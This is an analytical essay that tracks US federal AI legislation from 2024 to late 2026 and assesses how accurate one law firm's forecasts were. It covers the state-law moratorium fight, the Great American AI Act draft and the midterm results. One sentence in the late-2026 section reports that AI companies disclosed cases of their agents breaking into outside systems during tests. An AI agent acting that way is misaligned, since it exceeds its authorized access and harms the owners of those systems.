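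The post is probably wrong to credit Senator John Thune with legislation to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. Covington's own third-quarter update attributes this proposal to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act and names seven Senate sponsors, none of them Thune. Thune's main AI bill was a different one, which the same committee had also approved.

### After the election

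The third-quarter update, from Inside Privacy, is the best of the firm's 2024 editions on Congress. It groups bills by committee, so a reader can see where the activity was. In July, the Senate Commerce Committee had moved nearly a dozen AI bills, and the update describes four of them:

- The VET AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems.
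- The Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act would support American involvement in setting technical standards for AI.
- The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would codify the AI Safety Institute.
- The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from Thune and Klobuchar, would set testing, risk assessment and reporting requirements for "high-impact" AI systems.

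Covington described the last of these as a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for such systems. In May, the firm had found no sign in the roadmap that the senators were considering a comprehensive law. Two months later, a Senate committee approved a bill that went some way toward one. This shows that the committees, to which the senators had handed the work, were willing to go further than the roadmap.

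In the update, the lawyers also saw a "possibility" that one or more targeted bills with bipartisan support and committee approval "could advance during the lame duck period". That period runs from the November election to the start of the new Congress in January, when departing members still vote and leaders often clear unfinished business.

None of the four Commerce bills became law in that period, and neither did the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on federal agencies' purchase and use of AI that the update lists under another committee. Congress passed its annual defense bill in December, and Mintz's *Report AI Copyright Issues Delayed, Trump Builds AI Team* (2025) noted that the new law included AI provisions. Members often try to attach other measures to the defense bill because it passes every year. Covington had described one such attempt, an amendment that would add two bills on the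 government's use of AI. There is no sign that either bill became law.

The Senate did advance the TAKE IT DOWN Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Klobuchar, passing it on December 3. The bill met all of Covington's conditions, since it was narrow, had sponsors from both parties and had come through the Commerce Committee in July. The forecast was literally correct, but it was easy to meet because Covington hedged with both "possibility" and "could", and a bill can "advance" without becoming law. The update describes four of the committee's other AI bills but doesn't mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the one that later became law.

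### The TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law

The House did not pass the bill, S. 4569, before the Congress ended, so its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025 as S. 146. The Senate passed it again in February, and the House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2, as Inside Global Tech reported. President Trump signed it in May.

In its December post about the new administration, Covington expected Congress to keep working on nonconsensual deepfakes and gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act as its example. It also noted that Cruz, the bill's sponsor, was likely to chair the Commerce Committee. This forecast was more useful than the one in the third-quarter update because it named a bill and gave some reason to think it would advance.

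In October 2023, Covington forecast targeted laws in the "near future", but the signing took another 19 months and a new Congress, longer than the phrase suggests. Cruz did not introduce the bill until June 2024, so it was not among the pending bills Covington had listed. Covington was right that a narrow bill would pass before a general one, but its list gave clients little help in predicting which one.

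The law is also only partly about AI, since it covers real intimate images as well as AI-generated ones. It requires the platforms that host these images to remove them, but places no such duty on the companies whose models can produce them.

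## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over overriding state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing most of their laws on AI or on automated decision systems, such as software that screens loan applications. Covington's lawyers wrote about the moratorium on Inside Global Tech after a committee approved it. They described the wave of new state AI laws that formed its backdrop and noted that it exempted laws promoting the use of AI.

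The text changed before the full House voted. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the new version covered state laws regulating AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The phrase about commerce was probably meant to help the moratorium survive a court challenge, since the Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states. The House passed the tax and spending package containing the moratorium on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on the whole package.

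### The Byrd Rule and the broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. An ordinary bill would have needed Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about non-budget policy out of reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break it. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so the House text was clearly at risk of breaking the rule.

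Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get additional money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Cruz called this a "temporary pause", although it would still have lasted ten years.

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the new version in June. In Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), Covington's lawyers called her ruling a surprise but warned that the provision's path to becoming law was "far from certain". This was a good forecast, made on a day when the news favored the moratorium.

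MacDonough then reopened her review. Four days after Covington's post, Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the pause could stay only if its conditions applied to $500 million in AI grants and the text stated plainly that the broadband program's existing $42 billion was not at risk. Split evenly among the 50 states, the grants would come to $10 million each and the broadband money to $840 million each. A large state could easily have turned down the smaller sum and kept its AI laws.

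Covington's later account of the episode, on Inside Privacy, correctly describes the condition as applying to "additional" broadband funding. It omits the second review and these sums, so a reader could not tell from it how much a state stood to lose.

### The 99–1 vote

Members of both parties opposed the pause. Inside Privacy listed legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the pause would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy.

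Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws. Covington did not specify which laws, but Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that they included laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses.

The deal collapsed on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Blackburn joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the pause altogether. It passed 99–1, with Senator Thom Tillis voting no. The Senate then passed the rest of the package 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. President Trump signed it on July 4.

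The Senate disliked the idea less than the margin suggests. If only Tillis voted no, Cruz voted to delete his own provision. Once the compromise failed, its supporters had little reason to hold up a bill they badly wanted over a clause they were going to lose. The objections from governors and attorneys general are better evidence of resistance than the vote.

After the vote, Covington's lawyers wrote that Congress "could still consider similar legislation in another vehicle later this year", but that strong resistance in both parties cast doubt on future attempts. They quoted Representative Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had promised to keep working for preemption.

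A forecast like this is hard to get wrong because it allows for both another attempt and another failure, but it gave clients a reason to keep watching and a time frame for doing so.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In September, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, revived the idea by introducing the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388), which included a five-year moratorium on most state and local AI rules. Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act the same month, but it would apply to federal regulations. It would let the White House science office exempt AI companies from existing rules for two years while they tested products, according to Tech Policy Press' *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). Covington published a single post covering both Cruz's bill and the "light-touch" framework he released with it.

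The other vehicle was the annual defense bill. Republicans tried to attach a moratorium to it but gave up in early December, according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025). Both parts of Covington's July forecast had come true within about five months. Congress passed the defense bill with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

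The White House had meanwhile prepared to act without Congress. Reports of a draft executive order against state AI laws appeared on November 19, and Trump signed the final version on December 11. Its title had changed from one about "Eliminating State Law Obstruction" to the milder "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government needs an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by Congress. The order therefore relied on pressure, including threats to states' federal funding. Governors, civil society groups and lawmakers in both parties objected to those threats, and many questioned the order's legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

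Covington's headline on Inside Global Tech, "President Trump Signs Executive Order to Block State AI Laws", makes the order sound stronger than it was. The firm also calls the order the "culmination" of months of work by Republican lawmakers, but it would be more accurate to say that the president acted because that work had failed. Covington came closer in its November post, which described the draft order as a substitute for national legislation.

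On December 19, eight days after Trump signed the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act. The law made New York the second state to require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, to disclose safety information and file reports. In April, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described overturning state AI laws as "a distant goal" unless agencies or lawmakers acted.

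Covington's July forecast did not mention an executive order. This is a mild criticism because the forecast was about legislation, but a client who wanted to know whether state AI laws would survive also needed to know the president's options.

### The proposals of March 2026

In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a national AI law and Blackburn released a draft of her own. Covington's post on Inside Global Tech covered both as comprehensive plans for centralizing AI regulation. Eight months earlier, Blackburn had helped defeat the Senate pause. She seems to have objected then to removing state protections without replacing them, rather than to national rules themselves.

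The firm's first-quarter update also cautioned that large policy packages seldom pass whole, though parts of them may survive. This is sound as advice to look in a large bill for sections that could pass separately or as part of another bill, but as a forecast it is nearly impossible to refute. Axios reported in April that Republicans would struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into one bipartisan bill.

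In April, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had led the 2024 House task force, still introduced a large package, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516). K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) says it combines more than 20 earlier proposals and task force recommendations, on subjects such as technical standards, research computing, government purchasing and workforce training. Preemption, the harder subject, went into a separate document.

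### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its four titles cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Blackburn's draft in March and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 came earlier, so Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) overstates the act's novelty when it calls it the first comprehensive federal framework for governing AI proposed in Congress.

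The draft would impose new federal duties on AI developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from imposing their own rules on how companies develop AI models.

The federal duties depend on two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations used to train a model and $500 million in revenue. Performing that many operations would take almost four months on 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second. Together, the thresholds place the heaviest duties on a few rich companies and leave out most startups and university laboratories.

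Developers above the thresholds would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. An outside body, which the draft calls an Independent Verification Organization, would audit them twice a year. They would also have to report critical incidents to federal regulators. Tech Policy Press reports a maximum penalty of $1 million a day. A full year of such penalties would take nearly three-quarters of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue.

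The draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, oversee federal research on AI and work on standards and ways to reduce risk, rather than create a new agency.

### Too much preemption, and too little

The override is in section 121. According to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it covers state and local laws on developing AI models but not laws on their use or deployment. The draft would probably override New York's RAISE Act, which places duties on frontier developers. A state could still forbid landlords from using biased screening software.

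Many cases would be harder to classify. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children, a company might comply by retraining its model, which is development, or by filtering the finished product, which is closer to deployment. Courts would probably have had to decide where development ended and deployment began, and the three years might have run out before they did.

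| Proposal | What it would override | For how long | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most state and local laws regulating AI or automated decisions, except criminal laws and laws promoting AI | 10 years | A direct ban on enforcement |
| Senate pause, June 2025 | Much the same laws, in states that took the money | 10 years; 5 in the failed compromise | A condition on federal grants |
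| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | State and local laws on developing AI models, but not on using or deploying them | 3 years | Direct preemption, with new federal duties for large developers |

The 2026 draft is by far the narrowest of the three and the only one that would replace state rules with federal ones. It still drew opposition from both parties.

Covington reported in July that many House Democrats objected to the broad preemption for frontier developers. Their case is fairly strong. States had passed laws on frontier models while Congress had passed none, and if the federal duties proved weak, no state could have strengthened them for three years. The companies most affected were also gaining influence in Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI had just reported their highest quarterly lobbying spending, $1.6 million and $1 million, according to Axios.

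Many House Republicans and industry groups complained instead that the draft left too many state laws standing. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, or an employer that uses it to sort job applications, does not train frontier models, so it would have gained almost nothing from section 121. It would still have faced different rules in each state. The House moratorium of 2025 had offered such companies much more.

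The two complaints are hard to satisfy together. Extending the override to deployment would win over Republicans but lose more Democrats, and narrowing it would do the opposite. Stronger federal duties might have persuaded some Democrats to accept a wider override but would have reduced support among Republicans who wanted less regulation.

Covington described the problem as an "impasse" and judged that the draft was unlikely to advance as written that year. The words "as written" make that forecast more likely to prove correct, because sponsors publish discussion drafts expecting to revise them. It was still one of the firm's clearer forecasts, because it covered a specific text and had a deadline.

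The post appeared in July, at least three weeks after Brooks Pierce, a regional law firm, published its summary on June 9. Both firms could explain what the draft would do, but by July Covington could also report how members of Congress had received it.

### From July to December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan had followed their draft with the FRONTIER Act by early August, according to Steptoe. Congress had not enacted the Great American AI Act by early December, with only a few weeks left in the congressional term.

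In July, members of both chambers introduced bills that would require companies to test models before deployment and to be able to shut down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Obernolte-Trahan draft had seemed demanding in June, but it looked fairly moderate next to these bills because it relied on published safety plans and audits.

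By September, AI companies had disclosed more cases of their agents breaking into outside systems during tests, and the main dispute was over whether to slow the development of frontier AI. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that the process might not be quick. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed safeguards.

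Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Fast-tracking usually requires every senator's consent, so the failed attempts do not show that a majority opposed the bills. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, also held talks about a possible safety bill. All three had sponsored AI bills that passed committee in 2024, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

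The White House preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on frontier model safety. In October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic under existing consumer protection powers. Much of what the federal government did about AI that autumn therefore happened outside Congress.

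Covington's third-quarter update on Inside Global Tech again begins with federal AI legislation, and its opening lists costs among the issues members had focused on. Costs had been a concern since at least December 2025, when House Democrats asked federal energy regulators to make sure that data centers would not raise families' electricity bills.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. When the new Congress meets in January, Cruz and Guthrie will lose the committee chairs from which they pushed for preemption. A broad override like the House moratorium now looks very unlikely to pass.

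A Democratic AI law would face its own obstacles. The Democrats' 56 senators cannot overcome a filibuster without Republican help, and their 259 representatives are fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if every member votes. Democrats also have not agreed on a procedure. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

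Investigations will probably come sooner than legislation, because a committee chair can open one without 60 votes or the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, tells AI companies to review their past dealings with government and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

The annual defense bill remains the most likely vehicle for AI-related measures before January. This time the main push is for stricter controls on AI chip exports to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

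States may again move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates promised to act on data centers and digital surveillance. If these states pass more AI laws, companies will have more reason to seek a federal override, but Congress will be less willing to grant one.
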